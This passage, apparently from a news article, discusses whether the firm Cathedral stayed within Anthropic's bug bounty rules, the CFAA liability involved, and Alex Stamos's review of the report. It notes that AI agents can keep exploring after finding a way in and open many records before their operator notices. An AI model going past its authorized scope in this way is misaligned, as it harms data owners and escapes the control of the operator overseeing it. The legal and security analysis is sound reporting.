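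The distinction matters legally because a bounty program authorizes only the testing that its rules allow. A researcher who goes further may lose the promised protection and face liability under the CFAA. Anthropic may also have been unable to authorize every step, since it can permit tests of its own accounts but not necessarily of another company's software. AI agents make these limits easier to break by accident, because an agent can keep exploring after it finds a way in and open many records before its operator notices. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit in treating an agent as a tool, the operator will find it hard to blame the agent.

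Both companies have an interest in how people judge the result, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic wants customers to trust its security. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He said the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he regards the risk from connected applications as common. His judgment supports the value of the finding but does not settle whether Cathedral stayed within the rules, because a researcher can find a serious flaw and still look at more data than the owner allowed.
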